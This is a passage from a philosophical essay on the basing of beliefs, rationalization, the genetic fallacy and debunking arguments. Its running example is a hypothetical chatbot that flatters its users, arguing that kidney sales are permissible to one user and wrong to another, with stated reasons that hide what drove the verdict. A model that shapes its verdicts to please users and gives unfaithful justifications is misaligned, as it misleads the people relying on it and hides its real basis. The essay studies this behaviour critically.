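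Goldman judges the lawyer's belief by what controls it, which is the cards, while Lehrer judges it by whether the lawyer has understood the evidence, which he has. In ordinary life these tests usually agree, because people who see that something proves a conclusion usually believe the conclusion for that reason. Lehrer's story requires a lawyer who understands the proof but believes because of the cards. Such a lawyer may be hard to imagine, because someone who fully grasps a proof of innocence seems to believe in that innocence already, at some level, whatever he would prefer to believe. Some of Lehrer's supporters may be picturing a lawyer who is convinced by the proof in this way, while his critics picture one who is not.

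Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a kind of causal theory. Suppose the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards. He must then have lacked his wish to see the case closed, since it would have blocked the belief, and without that wish the proof would have caused the belief. Swain counts this hypothetical causing as enough for basing. Joseph Tolliver objects that this condition is too weak. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long a swing takes. Tolliver argues that, by Swain's test, her belief about the length would also be based on her belief about the swing time, even though she reasoned from the length to the time.

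Bondy and Carter defend part of Lehrer's verdict with a simpler case. A lawyer reasons carefully from good evidence to the conclusion that her client is innocent, but brain scientists have prevented the evidence from affecting whether she believes this. She would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter argue that she has still drawn an inference, because she regards her belief in the evidence as a good reason for believing the conclusion, and that drawing an inference is enough to base her belief on the evidence. They think her belief is plausibly justified. They don't claim that Lehrer's original lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card. A causal theorist can reply that the woman has correctly assessed the evidence, but that this is different from believing because of it.

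Suppose Lehrer's lawyer presents his proof in court. The proof can cause a juror who follows it to believe that the client is innocent. Goldman and Lehrer have no reason to disagree about this juror, who has never heard of the cards.

### The kidney argument and its readers

The model is in roughly the lawyer's position, with the user's opinion in place of the cards. If the kidney argument is sound, it justifies the conclusion that selling a kidney is permissible. But on a causal theory, the model's verdict is not based on that argument in the way the justification suggests, because the verdict changes with the user's opinion.

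If the user's opinion affects the verdict through premise 3, as Turpin's distinction allows, the verdict does rest on the premises, but premise 3 rests only on the user's approval. Whether the opinion acts through premise 3 or settles the verdict directly, it has taken the place of evidence.

A supporter of Lehrer could also judge the lawyer more favorably than the model. The lawyer looked at the evidence and found what it proved, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have found a proof of guilt if the cards had indicated guilt. But the model argued for the opposite conclusion when the other user asked.

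A reader of the kidney argument can be in the juror's position. Such a reader might look up the surgical death rate, compare it with the danger of diving or building work, think hard about exploitation and the other proposed differences, and conclude that selling a kidney is permissible. Even by a causal theorist's standards, that belief rests on the argument, because the reader's grasp of the premises produced it. The other user's opinion led the model to write the argument but isn't why this reader accepts it, so the reader's belief need not share the defect in the model's verdict.

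It can pass to a reader who takes premise 3 on the model's word, because then it matters how the model came to assert it.

A reader can also understand an argument without basing their belief on it. In the example, the model gives the argument for permissibility only to the user who already approves of kidney sales. If that user would have been just as confident without the argument, their belief doesn't rest on it, even if they can recite all three premises. The argument could have made more difference to the user who disapproved, but the model never gave it to them.

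These examples start with the support available for a belief and define a well-held belief as one that uses that support. Judging by its title, Hilary Kornblith's chapter "Doxastic Justification Is Fundamental", in *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* (2019), takes the opposite view. One way to develop this view is to say that support is available to a person only if they could reach the belief by reasoning well. A sound argument might then provide no justification to someone who cannot follow it. The kidney argument's value as support would therefore vary from reader to reader, but its soundness would not.

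### Grounds found afterwards

People often acquire a belief for a bad reason and find a good one later. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, begin with people who never find one. Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone keeps the money in such cases. If she had seen somebody else do it, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this *rationalization*: reasoning after the fact, steered by something that is no evidence for the conclusion and that the reasoner does not mention. (Davidson used the same word for any explanation of an act by the person's reasons, good or bad.)

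They contrast it with what they call *basis shifting*. A thinker starts out biased toward a conclusion, investigates, and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, which then become the new basis of the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on basing gives an example without bias. Someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because great poets are revolutionaries and Neruda was one. They notice that this doesn't follow, but by then they have learned that he won the Nobel Prize, which they regard as proof of greatness. They never stop believing that Neruda was great, but their reason changes.

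Suppose a man who hopes to sell his own kidney is already convinced that doing so is permissible when he comes across the comparison with dangerous jobs. Does his belief now rest on that comparison? Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions that help to diagnose rationalization, namely whether he would have been about as confident without this argument, and whether he would have thought it good enough if he hadn't wanted the money. If he would keep his opinion after learning that one seller in ten dies, his belief never depended on the comparison. The questions are not decisive, since even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an argument that would have convinced them anyway. Nor can the man settle the matter by introspection, because people tend to see much less bias in themselves than in others. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow only that a claim to have shifted basis "might even be reasonable"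 in some cases.

A researcher could run a version of the same test on a model. After the model gives the kidney argument, the user reports that the operation is far more dangerous than premise 2 states. If the model withdraws its verdict, the verdict has come to depend on that premise, whatever originally produced the verdict. But the user would have to keep expressing approval of kidney sales while reporting the danger. Otherwise the model might infer from the report that the user had changed sides, and change its verdict to match.

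### Reasons or only causes

A language model may not have motivating reasons at all. *Epistemic Reasons II* compares Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because a fortune cookie predicted it, with Jessie, who has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason, though a silly one. The lesion is a reason why Jessie has her beliefs, but she has no reasons for them. Everything that influences a model's verdict may be like the lesion, in that it causes the verdict without being the model's reason for it.

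How likely that is depends on how much reasoning requires, and philosophers disagree about this even for animals. Kornblith thinks it requires little. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest, but it stops doing this for a person who walks past every day without disturbing the nest. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird's representations affect one another because of their content. Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, replies that the same is true of an alarm system. He also describes a depressed person in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly triggers the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought triggers the second through its content, but the person isn't drawing a conclusion. To draw a conclusion, Boghossian says, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it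 for that reason, though this can happen tacitly.

Neither philosopher was writing about language models. A model whose answer depends on the content of its earlier steps would probably meet Kornblith's standard. It is harder to say whether it would meet Boghossian's. A model readily writes that its premises support its conclusion, but such sentences may not report what produced the answer, and it is unclear what it would mean for a neural network to tacitly take premises to support a conclusion.

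If a model has only causes and no motivating reasons, it has no real reasons to conceal, and comparing it to a corrupt Chancellor is misleading. Its justification can still be unfaithful, because faithfulness requires only a correct report of what produced the verdict, whether or not that was a reason. The premises can also still support the conclusion. If a short circuit sets off a fire alarm in a building that happens to be on fire, the people inside have an excellent reason to leave, even though the alarm had no reason to ring. They would have to check for smoke to find that out, because inspecting the wiring would only explain why the alarm rang.

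## When the origin of a belief or argument counts against it

Some inferences from the origin of a belief or argument are legitimate, and others are not. A reader who learns that the model was flattering its user may want to dismiss the kidney argument for that reason. Logic teachers would call this the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief or argument by its origin instead of by what supports it.

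### The fallacy and its relatives

Reference books usually trace the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook. Mortimer Adler had used a similar phrase in 1926, when he complained in *The Nation* that Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout. According to Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the term first described a mistake about scientific theories and later widened to cover beliefs of any kind. Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to infer from this that her position is wrong, just as it would be to infer that she is right if she had taken it bravely, at the cost of campaign contributions.

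Some textbooks treat the genetic fallacy as a kind of *ad hominem* argument, which attacks a person instead of what they said. The two overlap when a critic cites someone's motives, but an argument can be one without being the other. Rejecting an economist's forecast because she drinks is ad hominem, but it makes no claim about how she reached the forecast. Someone who rejects an idea because it came from a dream commits the genetic fallacy without attacking a person.

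C. S. Lewis gave a related vice the name *Bulverism* in 1941, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how they became so silly. Lewis compares this to dealing with a man who thinks he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to redo the sum rather than study his psychology. His wishes can explain an error only if the sum turns out wrong. Likewise, a critic who says that the kidney argument must contain a mistake, and that flattery explains it, still has to find the mistake.

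### Discovery and justification

The textbook warning rests on a distinction between finding a hypothesis and justifying it, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put in its best-known form in 1938. As Ward (2010) explains in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, the way a physicist finds a theorem belongs to what Reichenbach called the *context of discovery*, which is a subject for psychologists and historians. The way the physicist then presents the theorem, so that others can see how the facts support it, belongs to the *context of justification*. Ronald Giere suggests that Reichenbach had a pressing reason to insist on this distinction in the 1930s, because if a scientist's personal characteristics have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is valid, there can be no "Jewish" or "Aryan" science.

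The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are not a reliable way to learn about molecules, but chemists have since confirmed the ring by experiment, so we can accept it without trusting the dream.

Chemists who publish such experiments without mentioning any dream deceive nobody, because readers don't expect a chemistry paper to report how its author got the idea. A chatbot presents its reasons much as Reichenbach's physicist presents a theorem, but readers also take them as an account of how it reached its verdict. Its justification is therefore unfaithful if it reached the verdict some other way.

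Discovery and justification sometimes coincide. In an example Ward takes from Larry Wright, a driver hears a clunking sound and concludes that the car needs servicing. The sound caused the belief and is also good evidence for it. So the distinction between discovery and justification doesn't show that a belief's cause is never evidence for it.

### What an origin can count against

Someone who cites the origin of a belief or argument might be disputing that a conclusion is true, that an argument is valid, that a premise is true, or that a person is entitled to believe something.

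It is usually a mistake to infer from a claim's origin that the claim is false. Ward gives the example of Andy, who says that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities, mainly because he has paranoid schizophrenia. It doesn't follow that nobody is monitoring him. Ward doubts that the diagnosis even makes this likely, since people who care about Andy may well be watching him. A critic could make the inference valid by adding the premise that whatever people claim because of paranoid schizophrenia is false, but that premise is untrue.

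The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a belief's origin can count against it. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, published on the Blog of the APA, he imagines a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone. Once you learn that the friend suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking his claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

Ward and Boudry can both be right about their examples. The diagnosis cancels whatever evidence the person's word provided, so the claim is about as likely as it was before they spoke. A CIA wiretap on an ordinary person was very unlikely to begin with, but a family watching over a sick relative was not. People already disagreed about whether selling a kidney is permissible before the model produced its verdict. A reader who learns that the verdict followed the user's opinion can no longer count it as evidence, but has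 no new reason to think that selling a kidney is wrong.

A belief's origin can show that it is probably false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. The flattering model is also right half the time when it tells one user yes and the other no, since one of the two answers must be correct. But if most people who ask about a topic were mistaken about it, a model that always agreed with them would be mostly wrong too. Learning that it had simply agreed with a typical user would then be evidence against its verdict.

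Validity doesn't depend on who wrote an argument or why, but an argument's origin can affect how sure someone should be that it is valid. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether it can be right. His skill at spotting errors might reassure him, but less so if he had been working under stress or pressure to publish. The kidney argument is short enough for most readers to check its validity without relying on anyone's track record.

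A bad origin doesn't make a premise false either, unless the premise is about origins. If the model had argued that its verdict deserved trust because it had weighed both sides impartially, the flipped verdict would have shown that premise to be false. The actual premises are about jobs, operations and moral differences, and the flip doesn't show whether they are true.

Entitlement is different because it depends on the believer's situation as well as the facts. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of someone who decides whether to believe a claim by flipping a coin. Their belief would surely be unjustified, even if it were true. Some philosophers think that a person can remain justified while unaware of a bad influence on their belief, but Kahane argues that on any plausible view they lose their justification once they find out. Such information is an *undermining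 defeater*, which removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. They can regain their justification if they find other support, although philosophers disagree about whether that support must also be what sustains the belief, as the dispute over Lehrer's lawyer shows.

### When a belief's causes are evidence for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky begins *The Genetic Fallacy* by objecting to the idea that judging a belief by its origin is a fallacy. He asks what determines a belief's reliability if not its causes. People who cannot evaluate a chess position themselves will trust a move from Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because they know how its code searches through possible continuations. They are right to trust it, even though they are judging the move entirely by its origin.

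Klement accepts a range of inferences from a belief's origin to its truth. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight, their belief that it is there is probably true, because beliefs formed that way nearly always are. We can also safely infer that a belief is true if the fact it describes helped to cause it. But this inference is nearly circular, since nobody could know that the cat's being on the mat helped to cause the belief without already knowing that the cat was there.

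People rarely know for certain what caused a belief, so they often have to infer the best explanation. Klement (2002) imagines being convinced that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but unable to remember how he learned this. He knows he is unlikely to have guessed or consulted a magic eight-ball. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some similarly reliable way, so the belief is probably true. This argument from the mere existence of his belief to its truth is not fallacious.

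Some people defend moral beliefs in the same way. They point out that moral intuitions are broadly similar from person to person, and argue that the best explanation is that people have some access to moral truths. Klement doesn't endorse this argument, but he uses it to show when a genetic criticism is legitimate. A critic may reply that culture or biology explains the intuitions better. This reply is relevant, even though it sounds like a textbook case of the genetic fallacy, because the argument's main premise is about why people have those intuitions.

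People can have the same exchange about a chatbot. Suppose someone argues that a model has absorbed centuries of moral writing, so the best explanation of its verdict on kidneys is that it has recognised the right answer. The flipped verdict defeats this argument by making the user's opinion a better explanation. It doesn't affect the argument from dangerous jobs, which isn't about the model.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from its present justification, which consists of all the support and opposition now known. Kekulé's dream was a poor source, but that no longer matters because the experiments are enough on their own. When the evidence is less clear-cut, he thinks people should pay attention to where a belief came from. He calls this "the genetic heuristic", a term he takes from Hal Finney.

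He also warns that people change their minds less readily than they think, and that once an idea is in their heads they tend to find support for it everywhere. Someone who learns that a source was untrustworthy should therefore make an effort to doubt whatever it suggested to them, without adopting the opposite. If all the old ideas still seem right afterwards, that is suspicious. A user who has just discovered that the model was flattering them would do better to start again and look for moral differences between selling a kidney and doing a dangerous job than to ask whether premise 3 still seems true, which is too easy a test.

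### Debunking arguments

Philosophers call an argument that uses a belief's origin to show that it is unjustified a *debunking argument*. Set out in full, it has two premises:

1. A process insensitive to the truth produced the belief.
2. The believer has no independent support for it.

Therefore, the believer is not justified in holding it.

Kahane's example of such a process is a mother so devoted to her son that she admires everything he does and would have admired the opposite just as much. The flattering model responds to its users in much the same way.

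Kahane builds the second premise into his claim about the cause, which must rule out any process that does track the truth. Some writers have speculated, for instance, that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it might have caused the belief and led him to look for good reasons, which then sustained it. In either case, tracing his belief to the disease would not debunk it. Even a successful debunking argument would show only that Marx was not justified in believing what he did, not that he was wrong about alienation.

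The most discussed debunking arguments in ethics concern evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that saw a threat to its life as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People across cultures do tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Kahane quotes Darwin's remark that if humans had evolved more like bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

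Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these independent truths. If there is no relation, trusting our moral judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, certain judgments spread because they made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and the truth of those judgments played no part.

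Street finds it implausible that our moral beliefs are unjustified, and she blames realism for that result. Richard Joyce gives a similar argument but concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), much of the criticism of Street concerns her case against realists who say that evolution tracked moral truth. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* questions instead whether the causal explanation is complete. If people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they recognised good reasons for them, then an explanation that mentions only evolution and culture leaves something out, as it would for a competent mathematician's beliefs. This reply works only if there are moral truths to recognise, but if there are, the first premise of the debunking argument is doubtful.

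Everyday debunking is usually much cruder. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) lists familiar accusations, such as the charge that you believe something just because you are a liberal, a Christian or an American. Such influences are so common that some philosophers worry many of our beliefs are unjustified, while others doubt there is anything wrong with being influenced this way.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives a reason to doubt that naming a belief's cause is enough to discredit it. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is both a cause of his belief and his evidence for it. An accuser who says "you *just* believe that because" therefore uses "just" to add two claims, that the cause doesn't support the belief and that nothing else does either. These are the two premises of a debunking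 argument, and the accuser has to defend both.

### What a stated argument changes

Someone who gives an argument for their belief is offering the independent support that, according to the second premise, the belief lacks. A critic then has to show what is wrong with the argument. Boudry's example is the smoking ban. Nazi Germany passed the first one, and the tobacco industry pointed this out when Western countries later considered their own. The comparison was irrelevant because there was already overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful.

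He contrasts this with a Ouija board, on which a cup spells out messages under the hands of people who insist they are not steering it. Psychologists attribute the cup's motion to tiny muscle movements that the participants don't notice. The participants had no other evidence of spirits, so this explanation leaves their belief unsupported. Boudry concludes that the concept of the genetic fallacy is flawed, because a belief's history is irrelevant only when someone has a "rock-solid independent justification" for it. He is right that history matters when the other evidence is weak. But even moderately good independent evidence gives a belief some support, so a critic who ignores it and cites only the history is making a mistake.

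But a stated argument does not always provide independent support. The bias that produced the belief may also have produced the argument, as it did in the kidney case. Kahane argues that people who want to engage with the reasons anyway are confusing whether a belief *is* justified with whether it *could* be. He also thinks the search for better reasons has limits in ethics, because moral reasons eventually run out and leave only an intuition, such as the intuition that pain is bad. If someone debunks that intuition, the belief may have no other support.

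Street's worry is more general. People can test moral judgments only against other moral judgments, together with the non-moral facts. If natural selection distorted our moral judgments as a whole and realism is true, then moral reflection amounts to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". A realist who reconsidered premise 3 by thinking harder about exploitation would be relying on other moral judgments that are open to the same doubt.

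But the model's bias did not affect the surgical records, or another reader's sense of whether exploiting someone's poverty makes a purchase wrong. Evolution may well have distorted that reader's moral sense, but that would be just as much of a problem if a scrupulous philosopher had written the argument, so it is no special reason to distrust a model. The user who already approved of kidney sales is in a worse position to judge the argument, because the opinion that shaped it may also shape how they assess it.

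### "It says that only because it was trained to"

The fact that a chatbot was trained to give a moral verdict does not alone discredit the verdict, though people sometimes dismiss it for that reason. Someone's belief in atoms is likewise not discredited just because they learned it at school. In one sense, everything a model writes is a result of training, because developers train it to predict text and then adjust it toward answers that people or automated graders score highly. This includes correct statements such as that seven times eight is fifty-six.

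The fact that a model's moral view came from training becomes a serious objection to that view if the training was insensitive to the truth about the question. Graders can reward correct arithmetic because they can check it, but on a moral question they may reward answers that users like. The kidney experiment is much stronger evidence of insensitivity than the mere fact that the model was trained, because the verdict changed while the facts about kidneys stayed the same.

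A verdict that never changes may be harder to debunk. Suppose developers trained a model to condemn slavery whatever arguments a user offers. The model's answer would not depend on those arguments, but the developers chose it carefully and for excellent reasons, which is part of why users can rely on it. To debunk the answer, a critic would have to examine how the developers chose it as well as how the model produces it.

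It is a fallacy to infer from "The model says that only because it was trained to" that the model's argument is invalid. It is also a fallacy to infer that the verdict is false, unless there is reason to think that the training made the model wrong more often than right on such questions. By a standard close to Yudkowsky's, it is also a fallacy to treat the remark as settling the matter when the model has given reasons that the listener can assess without trusting the model.

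The remark is a fair reply to someone who believes the verdict only because the model gave it, if the speaker can show that the training did not track the truth on that question. It can also be fair against one premise and irrelevant to another. If a reader took premise 3 on the model's word but looked up the death rates for premise 2, evidence that training had taught the model to agree with its users would be a good reason to stop relying on premise 3, but no reason to give up premise 2.

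## The case for judging the argument on its merits

If a model's training does not make its arguments invalid, a reader might reasonably ignore the training and look at the arguments. That is the merits view, and its supporters can state their case as an argument:

1. Whether an argument is sound depends only on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.
2. Neither of these depends on what moved the speaker to give the argument.
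3. A reader can examine both.

Therefore, what moved the speaker is irrelevant to whether the reader should accept the conclusion.

The claim about soundness is true by definition, and the claim about motives is hard to deny except when a premise is about the speaker. The claim about motives applies to chatbots as much as to people. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested language models as moral assistants without first settling whether a model can be a moral agent. They argue that they could do this because the validity of the reasoning behind ethical advice does not depend on its origin.

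According to the same paper, a model that reaches a correct answer for the wrong reasons is "highly unreliable", especially in new situations. The merits view is consistent with this because it concerns an argument the reader already has, not the model's next answer. Someone who has confirmed every premise of the kidney argument can accept its conclusion, but shouldn't expect the model to be right about selling part of a liver.

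The claim that a reader can examine both things is the weakest of the three, because "can" is ambiguous. It might mean that the reader could do it with enough time and expertise, which is often true. But a reader who could look up the death rate of kidney donors and hasn't is still relying on the speaker, so the speaker's reliability matters. If "can" means that the reader does examine both, and does it well, the conclusion follows, but only for those readers.

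Even those readers may want to know about the speaker if the argument is unsound, since its conclusion might still be true. A doctor who gives a muddled explanation of why a mole looks dangerous may well be right, and her patient should ask how often she has been right before. In the kidney case, the model's verdict followed the user's opinion, so a reader who finds a false premise in the argument has no other reason to accept the verdict.

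### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues reach a similar position by examining programs meant to explain other programs' decisions. If a bank's model denies a loan to a man called Steve, one of these programs, LIME, might construct a simple formula that would also deny it. From the formula, Steve learns that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the formula is accurate only for cases close to his, and another applicant would get a different one. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalization. LIME is meant to provide motivating reasons but provides normative reasons at most.

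They think people can do without such explanations, because understanding how something works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. Conversely, a simple, transparent program might rank patients for donated organs by legitimate criteria but cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less.

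They argue that a patient low in the queue deserves a justification, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how the system distributes benefits and harms. That case might cite how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long each would probably live afterwards. People can assess it without looking inside the program, much as an appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave. A reader could treat the kidney argument the same way, as a possible justification, and disregard its failure as an explanation.

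However, Babic and colleagues conclude that justifications "should in general not be automated". They argue that facts cannot determine which moral principle to put first, and that nobody has a "moral microscope" for observing moral truths. A model might learn what most people think is right, but even unanimous opinion can be wrong, and they give slavery as an example. So they have in mind machines making decisions and people justifying them. In the kidney example, the machine also wrote the justification, which is the practice they are sceptical about.

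A supporter of the merits view can reply that a reader who tests the premises does the moral reasoning personally and outsources only the drafting. This seems right, but the reply depends on the reader testing the premises. Babic and colleagues offer no support for accepting the model's reasons without doing so.

They also care about how a series of decisions is made. In one of their examples, a health service treats the sickest flu patients first, discovers that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. The final group of patients may look balanced, but the service ought to disclose the switch and give a reason for it. The kidney model switched from "there is no other moral difference" to an objection about exploitation when a different user asked, without a good reason. By this standard, its conduct across the two conversations was unjustified, even if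 one of its two arguments is sound.

### Believing a speaker and being convinced by an argument

The merits view fits cases where we believe what someone says without believing the person, a distinction the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explored in her 1979 essay "What Is It to Believe Someone?". Yamaguchi, in *Can We Measure Trust in Knowledge Acquisition?*, recounts her example of Christmas crackers with messages inside. The messages in blue crackers are true and those in red ones are false. Smith knows this but Jones does not. When Jones opens a blue cracker and reads the message aloud, Smith believes what Jones said, but he doesn't believe *Jones*, because he is relying on the colour of the cracker.

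Someone who works through an argument and finds it convincing is in a similar position to Smith. They heard the conclusion from the speaker, but they accept it because they can see that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows. If they later learn that the speaker was lying, they can keep their belief, as Smith could if he learned that Jones had taken the message for a joke. Someone who accepted the conclusion only on the speaker's word would lose their reason for believing it.

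Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* centres on believing the speaker, as distinct from believing the statement. On his account, telling someone something means taking responsibility for its truth. According to Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, this gives listeners a right to complain if the speaker can't back it up. Moran distinguishes two ways a speaker can be sincere, by believing what they say or by having the justification they imply they have. A lawyer might have an excellent argument for a claim without believing it. A listener who wants a good reason to believe the claim needs the lawyer to have the justification, whether or not the lawyer believes the claim.

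This helps the merits view because it means that a speaker's grounds are more useful than their conviction, even to a listener who depends on their word. Graham also suggests that Moran treats stating the premises of an argument as an exception to his account of telling. That is plausible when the speaker offers the premises for the listener to judge, but the speaker does not control whether the listener judges them. A reader can treat premise 3 of the kidney argument as a proposal to test, but a reader who accepts it without testing it is believing the model.

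### When an argument makes authority unnecessary

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that the speaker should matter less as the listener comes to understand the argument better. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, each make a surprising claim about rocks. Their listener, Arthur, gives Barry's claim a probability of 90 percent and Charles's 10 percent, which is reasonable when he has only their word. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, and Arthur confirms the references. He should now consider Barry's claim at most slightly more probable than Charles's.

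Arthur hears arguments from two other speakers before learning their credentials. David gives a detailed, well-referenced case for a claim about physics, while Ernie's case for another claim depends on several leaps of faith. Whether Arthur then learns that both are physicists or that both are clowns, David's claim remains much more plausible. A listener who knows only a speaker's authority can therefore still learn a lot from the argument, but credentials add little once the listener fully understands it.

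If C is the conclusion, A is an argument for it that the listener has fully examined, and S is information about the source, the relation is:

P(C | A, S) ≈ P(C | A)

Once the listener has taken the argument (A) into account, learning about its source (S) hardly changes the probability of the conclusion (C). Statisticians say that A *screens off* S from C. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the probability is 90 percent, whether or not you also know that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's idealised picture, the truth gives rise to arguments, and experts form their beliefs in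 response to them. An expert's belief is then a sign that good arguments exist, and it adds nothing for a listener who already has those arguments.

This picture assumes that the expert's belief came from the argument, so it has to change when a justification is unfaithful. Yudkowsky says explicitly that Ernie's credentials stop mattering if his argument includes every step he took and all the support he considered. Suppose an experienced nurse is worried about a patient because of something in his breathing that she can't put into words, but when asked why, she cites a slightly raised temperature. Her stated reason is weak, but her worry is good evidence that something is wrong, even to someone who has already examined that reason. The kidney model left out only the user's opinion, which is no evidence about the morality of selling kidneys. A reader who has fully examined the model's argument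 can therefore ignore its verdict, which adds no further evidence.

Yudkowsky also allows that authority never becomes completely worthless. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had fifty more years of experience with probability than he did, and Yudkowsky thinks a statement from Jaynes should carry more weight than the same statement from himself. But he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point "algebra trumps authority". This assumes that the listener can follow the argument, since otherwise technical arguments are "just impressive noises". A commenter on the post points out that a single flaw can ruin an argument, and that someone who checks only part of it may miss the flaw. People also tend to overestimate how much they have understood.

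### A proof found by AI

A computer-checked proof comes closest to an argument that needs no trust in its author. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, which settled an important question about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

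PSI explains the conjecture with a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial stands for the probability that a quantum computer answers yes, and the switches are the bits of its input. Each small group of switches moves the dial by its own amount when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the reading varies much, a single switch must have a noticeable effect on it, however many switches there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can find the influential bits, read them one at a time, and predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. Quantum computers would then have no exponential advantage in how much data they must read to answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

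Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he announced it to his readers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing it anyway: Lean has certified it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which has four main steps. Neither of Aaronson's reasons concerns how the model came up with the proof or whether it described its thinking accurately. The theorem would be just as secure if the model had found the key idea by accident and made up a story about how it got there.

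Good faith does not guarantee a sound argument, as an earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture shows. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted their proof after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Nobody suggested that they had concealed their real reasons, and the proof would have failed even if their account of their reasoning had been perfectly faithful.

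Most people who believe the theorem still trust that Lean works, that the statement it checked is the conjecture and not something weaker, and that the experts read carefully. But they don't have to trust the author, and that is all the merits view requires. Unlike most moral arguments, the proof also has a conclusion that no omitted fact could make false, because a valid argument remains valid whatever true premises one adds to it.

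### The kidney argument, premise by premise

Someone could translate the kidney argument into Lean in a few lines, and the program would confirm that the conclusion follows from the three premises. But it would do the same for the opposite argument if someone added the premise that exploiting a seller's poverty makes the purchase wrong, so it can't show which set of premises is true.

Premise 1 is a moral principle that measures acceptable paid risk by the jobs society allows, and readers can test it by thinking of cases. If a country allowed mines in which one miner in fifty died every year, Premise 1 would permit any equally deadly way of earning money there, other things being equal. Many readers will think the country shouldn't allow the mines, and they could repair the premise by limiting it to jobs that society is *right* to allow. Readers can do all this without trusting the model,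 although those with different moral convictions may end up with different versions of the premise.

Premise 2, that selling a kidney is no riskier than such jobs, needs data that the argument does not provide. Ortiz and colleagues cite a surgical death rate below one in 10,000. A job that kills one worker in 100,000 each year reaches that level after ten years, so premise 2 seems true if "risk" means the risk of dying from the operation. But the estimates of kidney failure they report imply about 27 extra cases per 10,000 donors over 15 years. A reader who includes kidney failure in the risk must also include the injuries and illnesses that dangerous jobs cause, as well as the deaths. The figures also come from donors, and a market might attract sellers in poorer health.

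Someone who looks all this up is trusting surgeons and statisticians, much as Aaronson trusted Lean and the experts. This is still better than trusting the model, because the death rate in a medical journal doesn't depend on the reader's opinion of kidney sales.
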